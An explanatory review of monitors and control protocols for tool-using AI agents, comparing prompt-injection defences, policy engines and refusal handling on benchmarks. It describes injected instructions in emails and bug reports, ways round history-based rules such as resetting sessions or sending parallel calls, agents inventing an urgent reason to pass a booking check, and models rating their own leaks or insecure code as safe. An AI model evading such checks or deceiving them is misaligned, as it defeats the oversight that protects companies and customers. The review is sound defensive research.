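| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Added time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% | none |
| Repeat the user's request in the prompt | 27.8% | 85.5% | longer prompt |
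| Classifier that looks for injections | 7.95% | 41.9% | about 50 ms |
| Language model that prunes the tools | 6.84% | 71.8% | about 500 ms |
| ContrAgent | 11.1% | 71.8% | 0.16 ms |

ContrAgent was by far the fastest of the last three, but pruning the tools stopped more attacks and left the agent just as useful. ContrAgent's results also benefited from a list of legitimate targets drawn partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. A company would have to compile such a list itself, perhaps from an address book, and any missing legitimate recipient could cause a false alarm.

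The test was a replay, so no agent received a refusal. When the monitor blocked a call, the researchers counted the attack as stopped and the task as failed. A live agent might have finished the task anyway, or the injected text might have led it to try another route. As with the earlier results for ContrAgent, two of the three researchers work for the company whose software it grew out of. The researchers also tested contracts derived from the recorded attacks. These cut the attack success rate to 1.7%, but they were tested on the same attacks, so the figure doesn't show how well they would stop new ones.

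### Tracking where data came from

ContrAgent finds suspicious targets by comparing text. If an attacker's email spells out an account number in words and the model converts it to digits, the two no longer match, so the monitor misses the connection. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks the flow of data instead.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on CaMeL and describes how CaMeL works. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model extracts values from untrusted material but cannot send instructions to the first. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.

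Suppose an employee writes, "Send the March invoice to the supplier who emailed this morning." The first model writes a program that finds the email, extracts an address, finds the invoice and sends it. If the email also contains the sentence "attach the customer list", the list is not attached, because the program has no step for that. The attacker can still put a false address in the email, and the second model may extract it. But the interpreter labels the address as coming from an email, and the invoice's label lists who may read it. Before the send tool runs, a policy compares the labels and blocks the call.

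This protection depends on the interpreter tracking every value correctly, which is harder to prove because the interpreter runs Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even the restricted form of Python keeps features that make programs difficult to analyse before they run, such as variables whose type can change and errors that redirect the program.

Progent limits what an agent can do. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes its rules, which allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions and can specify what to do instead of a blocked call. The aim is *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs. For example, an agent summarising reports would not be allowed to use a payment tool.

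Tasks need different permissions, so Progent can have a language model write rules for each request. The prompts in *Progent* (2025) also ask a model to judge, after a tool call, whether the result requires new rules. This makes the permissions more flexible but again exposes them to attackers, because text in a tool result may cause the model to loosen them. The check on each call is still deterministic, but the rules it enforces are only as trustworthy as the model that updates them.

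*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a more general rule language. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent tries to make a payment and the amount exceeds a threshold, the user must confirm it first. A rule can also make the agent re-examine what it has done. The paper includes rules for code-running agents, robots and self-driving cars.

| Design | What the monitor tracks | Typical check |
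|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The current event and its context | Is this payment above the threshold? |
| Progent | Permissions for the current task | Does this task need the payment tool? |
| CaMeL | The source and permitted readers of each value | Did this address come from an email? |
| ContrAgent | The order and number of past actions | Did a policy check come before this refund? |
| Gu and Zhu's Petri net | Unspent approvals, the stage of the work and possible outside events | Is there an unused approval for this release? |

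These designs can complement one another. CaMeL could stop an agent from sending an invoice to a stranger, but without further rules it would not stop the agent from sending the invoice to the right supplier five times. A counter would catch the repeated sending but would not detect that an invoice was going to the wrong address.

### Approvals that work only once

The first four designs in the table have no model of what may happen after an action. ContrAgent, for instance, refuses an action only if no continuation of the session could satisfy the rule. It would therefore let an agent start a software release even if a later incident could turn the release into a violation, because the incident might not happen. A supervisor in Ramadge and Wonham's sense must take the possible incident into account before allowing the release.

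Gu and Zhu compute such a supervisor for an agent that writes a software patch, has it tested and scanned for security problems, obtains a person's approval and releases it. They describe the workflow as a Petri net, in which marks stand for approvals, budgets and finished steps. The monitor runs a proposed call only if it passes four checks:

1. The interface can match the text of the proposal to one of the net's transitions.
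2. A validator accepts the arguments, for example because a recipient is on an approved list.
3. The net contains all the marks that the transition needs.
4. The supervisor, which a program has computed from the net in advance, permits the transition.

If the agent obeys a hidden instruction in a bug report to deploy at once, its proposal passes the first check and may pass the second, but it fails the third because the net holds no mark for an approval. The attacker's wording doesn't affect the third check, which uses only the transition and the marks.

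The net's designer decides whether an action *spends* a condition or only *tests* it. Starting a release tests that no freeze is in force, and that condition still holds afterwards, but it spends the approval, just as each refund used up a mark in the earlier monitor place. If the net starts with no approvals, each release therefore needs its own. If software only records "approved: yes", the agent, or an attacker who controls it, could use the same approval for a second release.

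A mark can also carry information. Gu and Zhu attach a *hash* to each approval, a short code computed from the patch's contents. The net accepts the approval only for a patch with the same hash, so the agent cannot obtain approval for a harmless patch and release a different one. If the reviewer approves a patch with a hidden backdoor, however, all the marks are valid and the release goes ahead.

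### A release that nothing can stop

In the release example, the forbidden event is new software going live during a freeze, which an incident can start at any time. Gu and Zhu computed supervisors for five versions of the process. "States kept" are the states the synthesis algorithm does not remove.

| Version | Can the supervisor stop a rollout from finishing? | States | States kept | Can the agent deploy? |
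|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freezes never end | yes | 27 | 22 | no |
| 2. The agent can also abort a rollout | yes | 28 | 25 | no |
| 3. Freezes can also end | yes | 30 | 28 | yes |
| 4. As in 3, but rollouts finish by themselves | no | 30 | 24 | no |
| 5. As in 4, with a separate publishing step | no | 32 | 30 | yes |

In version 1, an incident may occur just after the reviewer approves the release. The freeze would then never end and the task could never be finished, so the supervisor has to block the approval. Being able to abort a rollout does not help when the agent hasn't used the approval yet. Version 3 works because the agent can wait for the freeze to end.

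Version 3 is unrealistic, though, because once a rollout has started, the company's deployment system completes it without further action by the agent. In version 4, the supervisor cannot prevent an incident or stop a rollout from finishing, so if an incident occurs during a rollout, the software can go live during a freeze. The algorithm therefore removes every state with a rollout under way, so a safe supervisor must never let a rollout start. In the two-machine factory, machine 1 could start safely whenever the buffer was empty, but no state in version 4 is safe for starting a rollout because an incident can always come next.

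The problem then affects earlier steps. If no rollout may start, an approval can never be used, so the supervisor tries to avoid dead ends by blocking approvals. But an approval is a person's decision. When Gu and Zhu treated the test verdict and the review as uncontrollable too, only the six finished states remained. The initial state was not among them, so no supervisor can keep the process both safe and able to finish.

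Version 5 changes the deployment system so that the rollout ends with the software installed but not live. A separate, controllable "publish" call then makes it live. If an incident occurs while the software is waiting, the supervisor blocks that call until the freeze ends. The algorithm removes only the two states in which software has gone live during a freeze, whether or not the review is controllable.

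The calculation leaves out how likely an incident is. Later in their analysis, Gu and Zhu assume rates at which an incident would interrupt about 2% of rollouts, and some companies might accept that risk in exchange for a simpler process. The solution also relies on publishing being nearly instantaneous. If publishing took an hour, an incident could occur during it, and version 5 would have the same flaw as version 4.

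Gu and Zhu also simulated attacks on the release agent, using a script in place of a language model. At each step, the script tried to deploy immediately with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 50%. Otherwise, it had a 15% chance of proposing a legitimate action two steps too early. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. The monitor allowed no release without an approval, and every task was completed, though the monitor refused about 1.5 harmless but premature proposals per episode. A simulated classifier blocked most injected proposals but not the script's own premature attempts, so it let through unauthorised releases in about 15% of episodes even when there were no attacks.

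The monitor's result of zero was certain in advance because the net cannot start a rollout without an approval mark. The simulation is more useful as a reminder that an honest mistake can do the same damage as an attack. It does not measure how often a real model would obey the injected text, and it did not test the fourth check because no incidents occurred.

### A policy engine in commercial use

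AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a monitor for tool calls as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS made the monitor generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The agent reaches its tools through a gateway, where a policy engine evaluates each request before the tool runs (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*).

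Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language, or describe them in English for a language model to translate into Cedar. The engine blocks everything by default. A "permit" rule allows a particular tool under particular conditions, and a "forbid" rule overrides any permit.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool with two requirements: only John may process refunds, and refunds are limited to $500 or less. The Cedar rule permits a call if the user's name is John and the amount is less than 500, so the engine would refuse John a refund of exactly $500, which the written requirement allows. At worst, this mistake annoys a customer, but the engine would enforce an overly permissive rule just as consistently, and that could cost money.

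Cedar rules have no loops and no memory of earlier calls, so software can translate them into formulas and prove properties of them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples of faulty rules that this analysis detects. One can never apply because it requires a customer to have both gold and platinum status. Another permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order.

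A third example compares two versions of a rule. Bulk discounts require at least 50 items, and the old version excludes limited-edition products. The new version excludes them only if the order is also for more than 200 items. The analysis reports that the new version is more permissive, although the extra condition makes it look stricter. For example, an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old version refused, now gets the discount. None of these checks would find the $500 slip, because that rule contains no contradiction and allows some refunds but not others. Finding it requires comparing the rule with the written requirement.

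Cedar keeps no record of earlier events, so it cannot by itself require that an approval came before a refund. AWS therefore released a second language, Dogwood, in the summer of 2026. Dogwood's rules can refer to earlier events in the session, but InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's automated analysis does not cover these conditions. Customers who need such rules therefore lose some of the proofs that the analysis provides.

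Rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions can also fail when the agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ's article gives an AWS example in which an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total and requests three transfers of $2,000 simultaneously. If the rule adds up completed transfers, all three pass because the total is still zero when each request arrives. Adding up requested transfers instead would make the rule refuse the third.

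AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule for single-use approvals like those in the Petri net. It permits a transfer if no other transfer has been completed since the last approval. As written, this rule seems to have the same weakness, because two simultaneous transfers could both use one approval if the engine checks each before the other is completed. In the Petri net, the monitor handles proposals one at a time, and the first transfer removes the mark as soon as it is admitted, so the second transfer fails.

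A caller can also get around rules based on a session's history. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that the caller supplies the session's identifier and can reset a limit by starting a new session. Each condition can cover at most the previous 24 hours, so a rule cannot take into account an approval from two days ago. AWS recommends limits on the number of calls for guiding cooperative agents, not as a security control against a determined caller.

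The gateway covers only requests that go through it, so an agent that also has a command line may not be subject to complete mediation. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an AWS tool, still in preview, that addresses this by confining the agent on the user's computer. The agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic all have to pass the policy engine, which keeps one shared history. A rule can therefore block network requests after the agent has read a customer file, whichever program it used. Files that the user grants the agent directly are an exception, because the history doesn't record when the agent reads them.

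Confining the agent this way requires much more trusted code, including two interpreters. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who wrote about the design, acknowledges that more code means more bugs and that a bug could let an agent bypass the policy. Anderson requires a monitor to cover everything and to be small enough to analyse completely, and these requirements are hard to meet together when the agent can run arbitrary programs.

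Writing the rules is still laborious. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Help Net Security, December 2026) describes a preview service in which a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures and records of past tool calls. The service then uses automated reasoning to check for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach resources it should not. Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded calls the new rules would have blocked.

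## What happens after the monitor refuses?

Replaying recorded calls shows which of them new rules would have blocked, but not what the agent would have done next. In Ramadge and Wonham's theory this question hardly arises, because an event the supervisor disables does not occur. When the supervisor of the Tilburg lock disables the command to open a gate, the gate stays shut. A language model receives the refusal as an error message and usually proposes something else, or the same thing again. Each new proposal requires another call to the model, which takes time and costs money, and the model's input now includes the refusal.

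*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that, in general, records of an agent running without a monitor are not enough to work out how safe and useful it will be with one. A company has to run the agent and the monitor together to find out.

### The price of a retry

Gu and Zhu use a small example to show that a permissive supervisor can be inefficient. An agent has to reach a goal, either directly or through a room. Being in the room is safe, but one act inside it is forbidden. At the start, the agent proposes to enter the room with probability *a* and otherwise proposes the direct route. In the room, it proposes the forbidden act with probability *b* and otherwise leaves for the goal. After a refusal, it chooses again with the same probabilities.

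The maximally permissive supervisor refuses only the forbidden act. The agent makes one call at the start. With probability *a* it is then in the room, where each call has a 1 − *b* chance of taking it out, so it needs 1/(1 − *b*) further calls on average. The expected total is

1 + *a*/(1 − *b*).

A stricter supervisor also forbids entry to the room. The agent then stays at the start until it proposes the direct route, which takes an average of

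1/(1 − *a*)

calls. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.9, the permissive supervisor costs 1 + 0.5/0.1 = 6 calls and the strict one 1/0.5 = 2. Taking away a safe option lets the agent finish in a third of the calls.

The strict supervisor needs fewer calls whenever *b* is greater than *a*. As *b* approaches 1, the number of calls under the permissive supervisor grows without bound, while the number under the strict one stays at 2. This could happen if an injected instruction to perform the forbidden act remained in the agent's context. The comparison also depends on whether one counts calls or refusals. If *b* is 0.6, the permissive supervisor needs slightly more calls (2.25 against 2) but issues fewer refusals (0.75 against 1).

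A cap on the number of calls limits the compute used, but some tasks then fail. With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.9 and a cap of ten calls, the agent fails under the permissive supervisor if it enters the room and then proposes the forbidden act nine times in a row. The chance of this is 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 19%. Under the strict supervisor, the agent fails only if it proposes the room ten times in a row, a chance of about 0.1%.

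### When to refuse a safe action

The maximally permissive supervisor takes no account of what the planner is likely to propose. Gu and Zhu add a second calculation that does. Let *J*(*x*) be the lowest expected number of calls still needed to finish from state *x*. Suppose the agent is in *x* and proposes a safe action that leads to state *y*. The call has already been made, so if the supervisor allows the action, the agent needs *J*(*y*) more calls. If the supervisor refuses, the agent is still in *x* and needs *J*(*x*) more. The supervisor should therefore refuse a safe action exactly when

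*J*(*y*) > *J*(*x*).

In the example, *J* is 10 in the room and 2 at the start, so the supervisor forbids entry. If *b* were 0.3, *J* would be about 1.4 in the room and 1.7 at the start, and the supervisor would allow it. The values of *J* and the supervisor's decisions depend on each other, so a program has to solve for them together. The rule allows the action when the two sides are equal, so the result is the most permissive of the supervisors with the lowest cost.

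Gu and Zhu applied the rule to their software-release agent, which has to run tests and a security scan in either order. They assumed that once the agent has run the tests but not the scan, it asks to deploy with probability *h*. The monitor refuses every such request because the Petri net holds no approval, but each request uses up a call. Requiring the scan first prevents these requests, but the monitor then has to refuse the tests whenever the agent proposes them first. With the illustrative values they chose for the other probabilities, the scan should come first if *h* is above 43/60, or about 72%. At *h* = 0.9, this order cuts the extra refusals from 4.4 to 1.2 per run, and a single monitor place can enforce it.

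The probabilities are estimates of how the planner behaves, but safety does not depend on them. The second calculation only removes actions from the set that the first found safe, so a wrong estimate can only waste calls, though sometimes many. For example, if the true values are *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.01 but an engineer estimates them as 0.5 and 0.99, the supervisor forbids entry and the agent needs 100 calls on average instead of 2.

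Gu and Zhu's weakest assumption is that a refusal doesn't change how the planner behaves. They acknowledge that a real model may adapt, repeat the refused call every time or abandon the task. They also assume that the agent can't see which actions the monitor would allow, since it could otherwise choose from them. Their formulas therefore leave out giving the agent better information, which may be the easiest way to avoid retries.

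### A verified plan to return to

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) gives the agent a plan that a program has verified before the agent uses any tool. For each domain, a language model reads the written policy and the tool descriptions, then drafts rules about the order of calls and the origin of data, a contract for each tool, and *sub-plans* for standard procedures. A contract states what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. People then check the rules and contracts and add missing ones, which took a few hours per domain.

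Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. Among other things, the policy requires the agent to check first that the customer has not flown any of the flights. The language model writes a plan as a short program that looks up the reservation, calculates its age, and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then checks three properties along every path through the plan:

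1. Every call satisfies its tool's contract.
2. The plan cannot get stuck.
3. Every rule holds by the time the plan ends.

This plan fails the third check because no path includes the step that looks for flown flights. The planner receives the diagnosis and tries again, up to eight times in the main tests. If no version passes every check, the agent goes ahead with the best partly verified plan.

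The agent can still depart from a correct plan, so a monitor also checks every call against the rules and contracts. If the agent tries to cancel without checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing step. The agent can then check for flown flights and retry the cancellation, which now passes. Throughout, the agent sees the plan's remaining steps as a flowchart, but it doesn't have to follow them. For example, if the customer also asks about a second reservation, the agent may look it up even though the plan contains no such step. Soteria also has a strict mode that would block this harmless call.

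He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks. The airline and retail tasks came from τ²-bench, and the others from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and other software. They compared Soteria with no monitor, a language-model judge (NeMo Guardrails), AgentSpec, and a monitor called Agent Behavioral Contracts. The table shows the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule for the best of these four alternatives and for Soteria.

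| Model | Airline, 50 tasks | Retail, 114 tasks | Toolathlon, 43 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20% → 35% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 39% → 46% | 2% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 5% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 46% → 90% | 12% → 19% |

With Soteria, no agent broke a specification in any task. The best alternative kept to the specifications in 93% of the tasks in a domain. The monitor enforced the same specifications that the researchers used for grading, which makes full conformance less impressive. The researchers also corrected some specifications and added others while auditing the results. Full conformance therefore does not show that the agents followed the parts of the written policies that the specifications left out.

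The completion rates are more informative, but they depend on counting a task as failed if the agent broke a rule. Without that condition, Opus 4.6 finished 30% of the Toolathlon tasks with no monitor and 19% with Soteria. On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria did at least as well as every alternative even by this looser measure.

The researchers added the parts of the design one at a time on the airline tasks to find out which ones mattered. Each entry gives the share of tasks completed without a violation, followed by the total number of violations.

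| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44%, 13 violations | 32%, 27 violations |
| Verified plan | 46%, 10 violations | 32%, 24 violations |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 50%, 12 violations | 38%, 22 violations |
| Verified plan with sub-plans and monitor | 60%, no violations | 62%, no violations |

Verifying the plan achieved little without the monitor to enforce the rules. Sub-plans mainly made verification easier, with 65 of 68 plans passing when they were used and 38 of 60 when they were not. But every version had a plan, so the test does not show how well the monitor would work without one. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, which enforced a translation of the same rules without a plan and reached 50% and 36%. This suggests that the plan helps agents recover, although AgentSpec also failed to block some violations.

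The advantage is also less certain than it appears in the main table. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, they allowed only three attempts to repair a plan, to save money. Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks on average and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. Soteria still had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

Planning also costs money, because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost about 12 cents, compared with 3 cents without a monitor. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and Soteria cut their cost with Opus 4.6 from 97 cents to 43 because the agent wasted fewer steps.

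### What the agent receives with a refusal

The simplest response is to block the call and leave the rest to the agent. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can fail. A traveller asks for a business-class seat on a 90-minute flight. The company's manual allows this only for an urgent reason, and the traveller has given none, so the agent should book economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest an alternative, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight.

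An explanation gives the agent more information, but the agent may not use it honestly. With no monitor in place, the booking tool itself rejected the business-class request with a message that an urgent reason was required, and the agents often invented one. An explanation also doesn't help if it is wrong. In another flight-booking task, a language-model judge called DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because it wrongly required the customer's confirmation for all of them. The agent repeated the same three calls until it reached its limit.

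When Anand and colleagues' own monitor, MENTOR, blocks a call, it suggests one that would pass. For the business-class booking, it suggests the same booking with the class changed to economy. Like the water-tank shield, MENTOR treats the workflow as a game against the environment, but it also works out which calls bring the agent closer to finishing. It prevents the agent from ending the session while required steps remain, up to a limit on the number of calls.

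The table compares these responses for Gemma 4, a small open model. It shows how often the agent succeeded in all five attempts at a task.

| Monitor | Response to a forbidden call | Company operations | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 51% | 16% |
| AgentSpec | block | 62% | 19% |
| DynaGuard | block and explain | 28% | 19% |
| MENTOR | block and suggest a call | 72% | 40% |

These figures favour suggestions, but the monitors also differed in how accurately they judged the calls. DynaGuard's poor result in company operations may be due to its mistakes rather than its explanations. The standard errors are 5 to 7 percentage points, so the retail result is stronger evidence for MENTOR than its ten-point lead over AgentSpec in company operations.

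If a company has access to the probabilities with which the model picks its next word, MENTOR can also set the probability of a forbidden tool's name to zero. The model then cannot propose that tool, which is close to disabling an event in classical supervisory control. This helped Llama 3.1, a small model that often failed to act on written advice in these tests. But on a second benchmark, written advice worked better for all four models tested, including Llama. MENTOR still has to check each finished call, because two values that are allowed separately may be forbidden together.

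A monitor can also make the substitution itself, without asking the agent. Ray proves that this does not let a monitor enforce any rule that it could not enforce by blocking, but it can preserve more of the agent's useful work. However, the monitor must tell the agent about the change. If it reduces a $50 refund to $42 without doing so, the agent may tell the customer to expect $50. Suggesting the $42 refund avoids this problem because the agent then requests that amount itself.

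Some procedures go wrong before the agent attempts anything a monitor could refuse. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compares two methods that use a language model to judge the agent's progress. PolicyGuard explains missing steps when the agent attempts a risky call. PolicyGuide follows the whole workflow and gives the agent the next step after each customer message. The table shows how often a GPT-5.4 agent succeeded in all four attempts at a task.

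| Guidance | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 60% | 19% |
| At risky calls (PolicyGuard) | 58% | 61% | 20% |
| Through the whole workflow (PolicyGuide) | 62% | 61% | 61% |

Telecom support consists largely of diagnosing a fault, instructing the customer and checking the result. The agent may do all this without changing anything in the company's systems, so PolicyGuard has no call to check. In the other two domains, where few rules concern the order of steps, PolicyGuide had little or no advantage over PolicyGuard. When simulated customers tried to manipulate the agent, attacks succeeded least often under PolicyGuide. But PolicyGuide offers no guarantee, because it blocks only the first unauthorised call after each customer message, and the call goes through if the agent immediately repeats it. A company that needs a guarantee would have to add a binding monitor.

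Retries have to stop eventually. *OSGuard* (2026) allows an agent two revisions of a blocked action. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), an agent that runs out of retries is permanently blocked, and a person receives the full history with the monitor's feedback. A limit also improves safety if the monitor can make mistakes, since every retry is another chance of a wrong approval. Sometimes the agent should not retry at all. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) instructs the agent to drop the action if the user's request is itself harmful, and otherwise to revise the action and resubmit it.

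Asking a person for help can complete a task that the agent cannot finish, but agents also ask needlessly. On the retail tasks, Opus 4.6 without a monitor transferred 23 customers to a human when it should have made the change itself. In one case, the agent made 11 calls to look up everything it needed to exchange an item, then transferred the customer anyway. With Soteria's plan, the same model completed the exchange. Gu and Zhu's calculation can discourage such transfers by penalizing any run that ends with a person taking over.

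### What a refusal can reveal

More informative refusals help agents finish their tasks, but Chinaei (2026) argues in *Causality Laundering* that a refusal, or the reason given for it, can reveal protected facts. Chinaei proposes recording each refusal and treating the agent's next action as possibly influenced by it, though this also flags some harmless actions.

Gu and Zhu would hide the list of permitted actions, so that an attacker could learn it only one refusal at a time. The attacker could still learn the list, though more slowly, and an honest agent would lose information it could use. How much a refusal should explain depends on the rule. If the rule comes from a travel manual that all of a company's employees can read, quoting it reveals little and may help the agent book an economy seat on its next attempt. If the rule protects a confidential record, it is safer to give the agent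 the same unexplained refusal whatever the reason and send the explanation to a person allowed to see it.

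## Can a language model check plans, its own or another's?

A travel manual's provision allowing business class for "an urgent reason" is hard to turn into a fixed rule. A program can test whether the traveller gave a reason, but it cannot determine that a parent's illness counts and a concert does not unless someone lists every case in advance. A language model can read the explanation and judge it. The planner could review its own proposals this way, or a second model could.

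Judging a whole session can also require context that fixed rules leave out. Xiao and colleagues ran ContrAgent on R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 recorded agent sessions, 301 of them unsafe. Its rules flagged 87% of the unsafe sessions, and 97% of the sessions they flagged were unsafe. A monitor would have had to understand what the text meant to recognise the rest. AgentAuditor, a judge that combines a Gemini 2 model with a memory of past cases, did better overall than ContrAgent, though GPT-4o without such a memory did worse.

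Switching to a better model also improves the model's judgement but leaves fixed rules unchanged. In a sample of recorded sessions from SOPBench, the customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed a forbidden action in 417 sessions and GPT-5 in 14.

A more general argument comes from computer science, where checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. Colouring a map so that no two neighbours match may require trying many combinations, but checking a finished map only requires looking at each border once. If plans are also much easier to check than to write, a model that often writes bad plans might still recognise them as bad.

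### Early tests of self-checking

The first systematic tests went against this argument. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached the goal. The models did worse when the researchers renamed the actions and objects, a change that makes no difference to conventional planning software. They concluded that language models mostly recalled plans similar to ones they had seen. If so, it would not matter that checking takes fewer steps than planning, because the models were not carrying out the steps of either.

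Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problem, with 100 of each. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, connected points must have different colours, like neighbouring countries on a map. In Blocksworld, the player rearranges stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names disguised. GPT-4 proposed an answer, received a verdict and tried again if the answer was rejected, for up to 15 rounds. The verdict came either from GPT-4 itself or from a program that is always right.

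| Task | First answer correct | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks and names the first error | Program checks, GPT-4 gets no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-checking made the results worse on three of the four tasks because GPT-4 often misjudged answers. In a separate test of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so in the main test it often discarded a right answer and ended with a wrong one. In Blocksworld it more often made the opposite mistake, which is more dangerous in a monitor, and accepted 64 of 345 wrong plans.

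The last column shows runs in which GPT-4 received the original question again until the program accepted an answer. On two of the tasks, this worked about as well as detailed feedback, so much of the benefit came from having many guesses and a reliable way to pick out a correct one.

Kambhampati and colleagues designed *LLM-Modulo* around this division of labour. A language model proposes a complete plan, and a set of *critics* examines it. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether each action is possible at its point in the plan, or whether a trip stays within budget. Soft critics judge style and preferences, and may be language models. A controller merges the criticisms into a new prompt, and the loop repeats until every hard critic approves. With a program as the critic, a language model solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of a set of delivery problems. On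 Mystery Blocksworld it solved only about 10%, because it rarely proposed a plan the critic could accept.

LLM-Modulo approves a whole plan before the first step runs, whereas ContrAgent checks one call at a time. Approving the whole plan first suits a puzzle whose moves have predictable results better than a conversation in which the next step depends on a customer's reply.

### What newer models can do

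Part of the early failure may have come from how researchers asked models to check plans. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, a stricter procedure. For each action in its plan, the model had to look up the preconditions, decide whether they held, and write out the resulting state before going on. Accuracy on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. It reached 89.3% when the model critiqued each plan five times and took a majority vote, compared with the 91.5% that perfect verdicts would have given.

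The benefit of self-checking depended heavily on the instructions. On a harder set of problems, self-checking with the full instructions raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. The gain shrank as the researchers removed parts of the prompt. When they asked the model only to verify the plan by reasoning about it, without telling it to check each action, accuracy was 57.5%, hardly better than with no check. Even with the full instructions, most of the remaining errors were wrong plans that the model had accepted.

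In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify plans from PlanBench, a benchmark from Kambhampati's group, as valid or invalid. GPT-4o classified 80.37% of the plans correctly, and GPT-5 classified 99.59% correctly even with its reasoning effort set to low.

Models have also become good planners. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks. The best conventional planner, with 30 minutes per problem, solved 234. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20, but GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 and GPT-5 solved 152. On easier problems from PlanBench, including Mystery Blocksworld, Gemini 3 Flash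 averaged about 97% without planning software, according to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025).

The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date, although some researchers still design systems on that assumption. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (2026), describe models as limited on long plans and let a conventional planner choose the steps of a trip. Language-model agents then make the bookings, and another component checks for conflicts after each one. If an agent books a flight that conflicts with the schedule, the planner makes a new plan after the booking has gone through.

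Malicious input can still make strong planners fail. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a model to choose misleading names for actions and objects, and the names cut planning success by over 70%.

Corrêa and colleagues also point out that a language model gives no guarantee that its plan is valid. They ran every plan through VAL, a conventional plan checker, and discarded those that failed. Anyone who wants to use Gemini's plans would also need to check them, since a valid plan of 200 steps may look like one with a mistake at step 140. GPT-5 could check them instead, but at 99.59% accuracy it would give about four wrong verdicts per thousand plans. That rate might be acceptable to a travel agency but not to a bank that moves large sums. PlanBench also supplies a complete description of what each action requires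 and changes, which a company's policy manual rarely does.

### Reviewing an action in the same conversation

Accuracy on a fixed set of plans can overstate how well a model will check its own work. Many coding agents write a change to a program and then judge, in the same conversation, whether it is safe to accept. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same action in two settings, either after the model had apparently just taken it or when a user presented it in a new conversation.

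The models tended to rate an action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output. In one test, planted comments in files led the model to write insecure code. It was then up to five times as likely to approve that code in the original conversation as in a new one. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 in the original one. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

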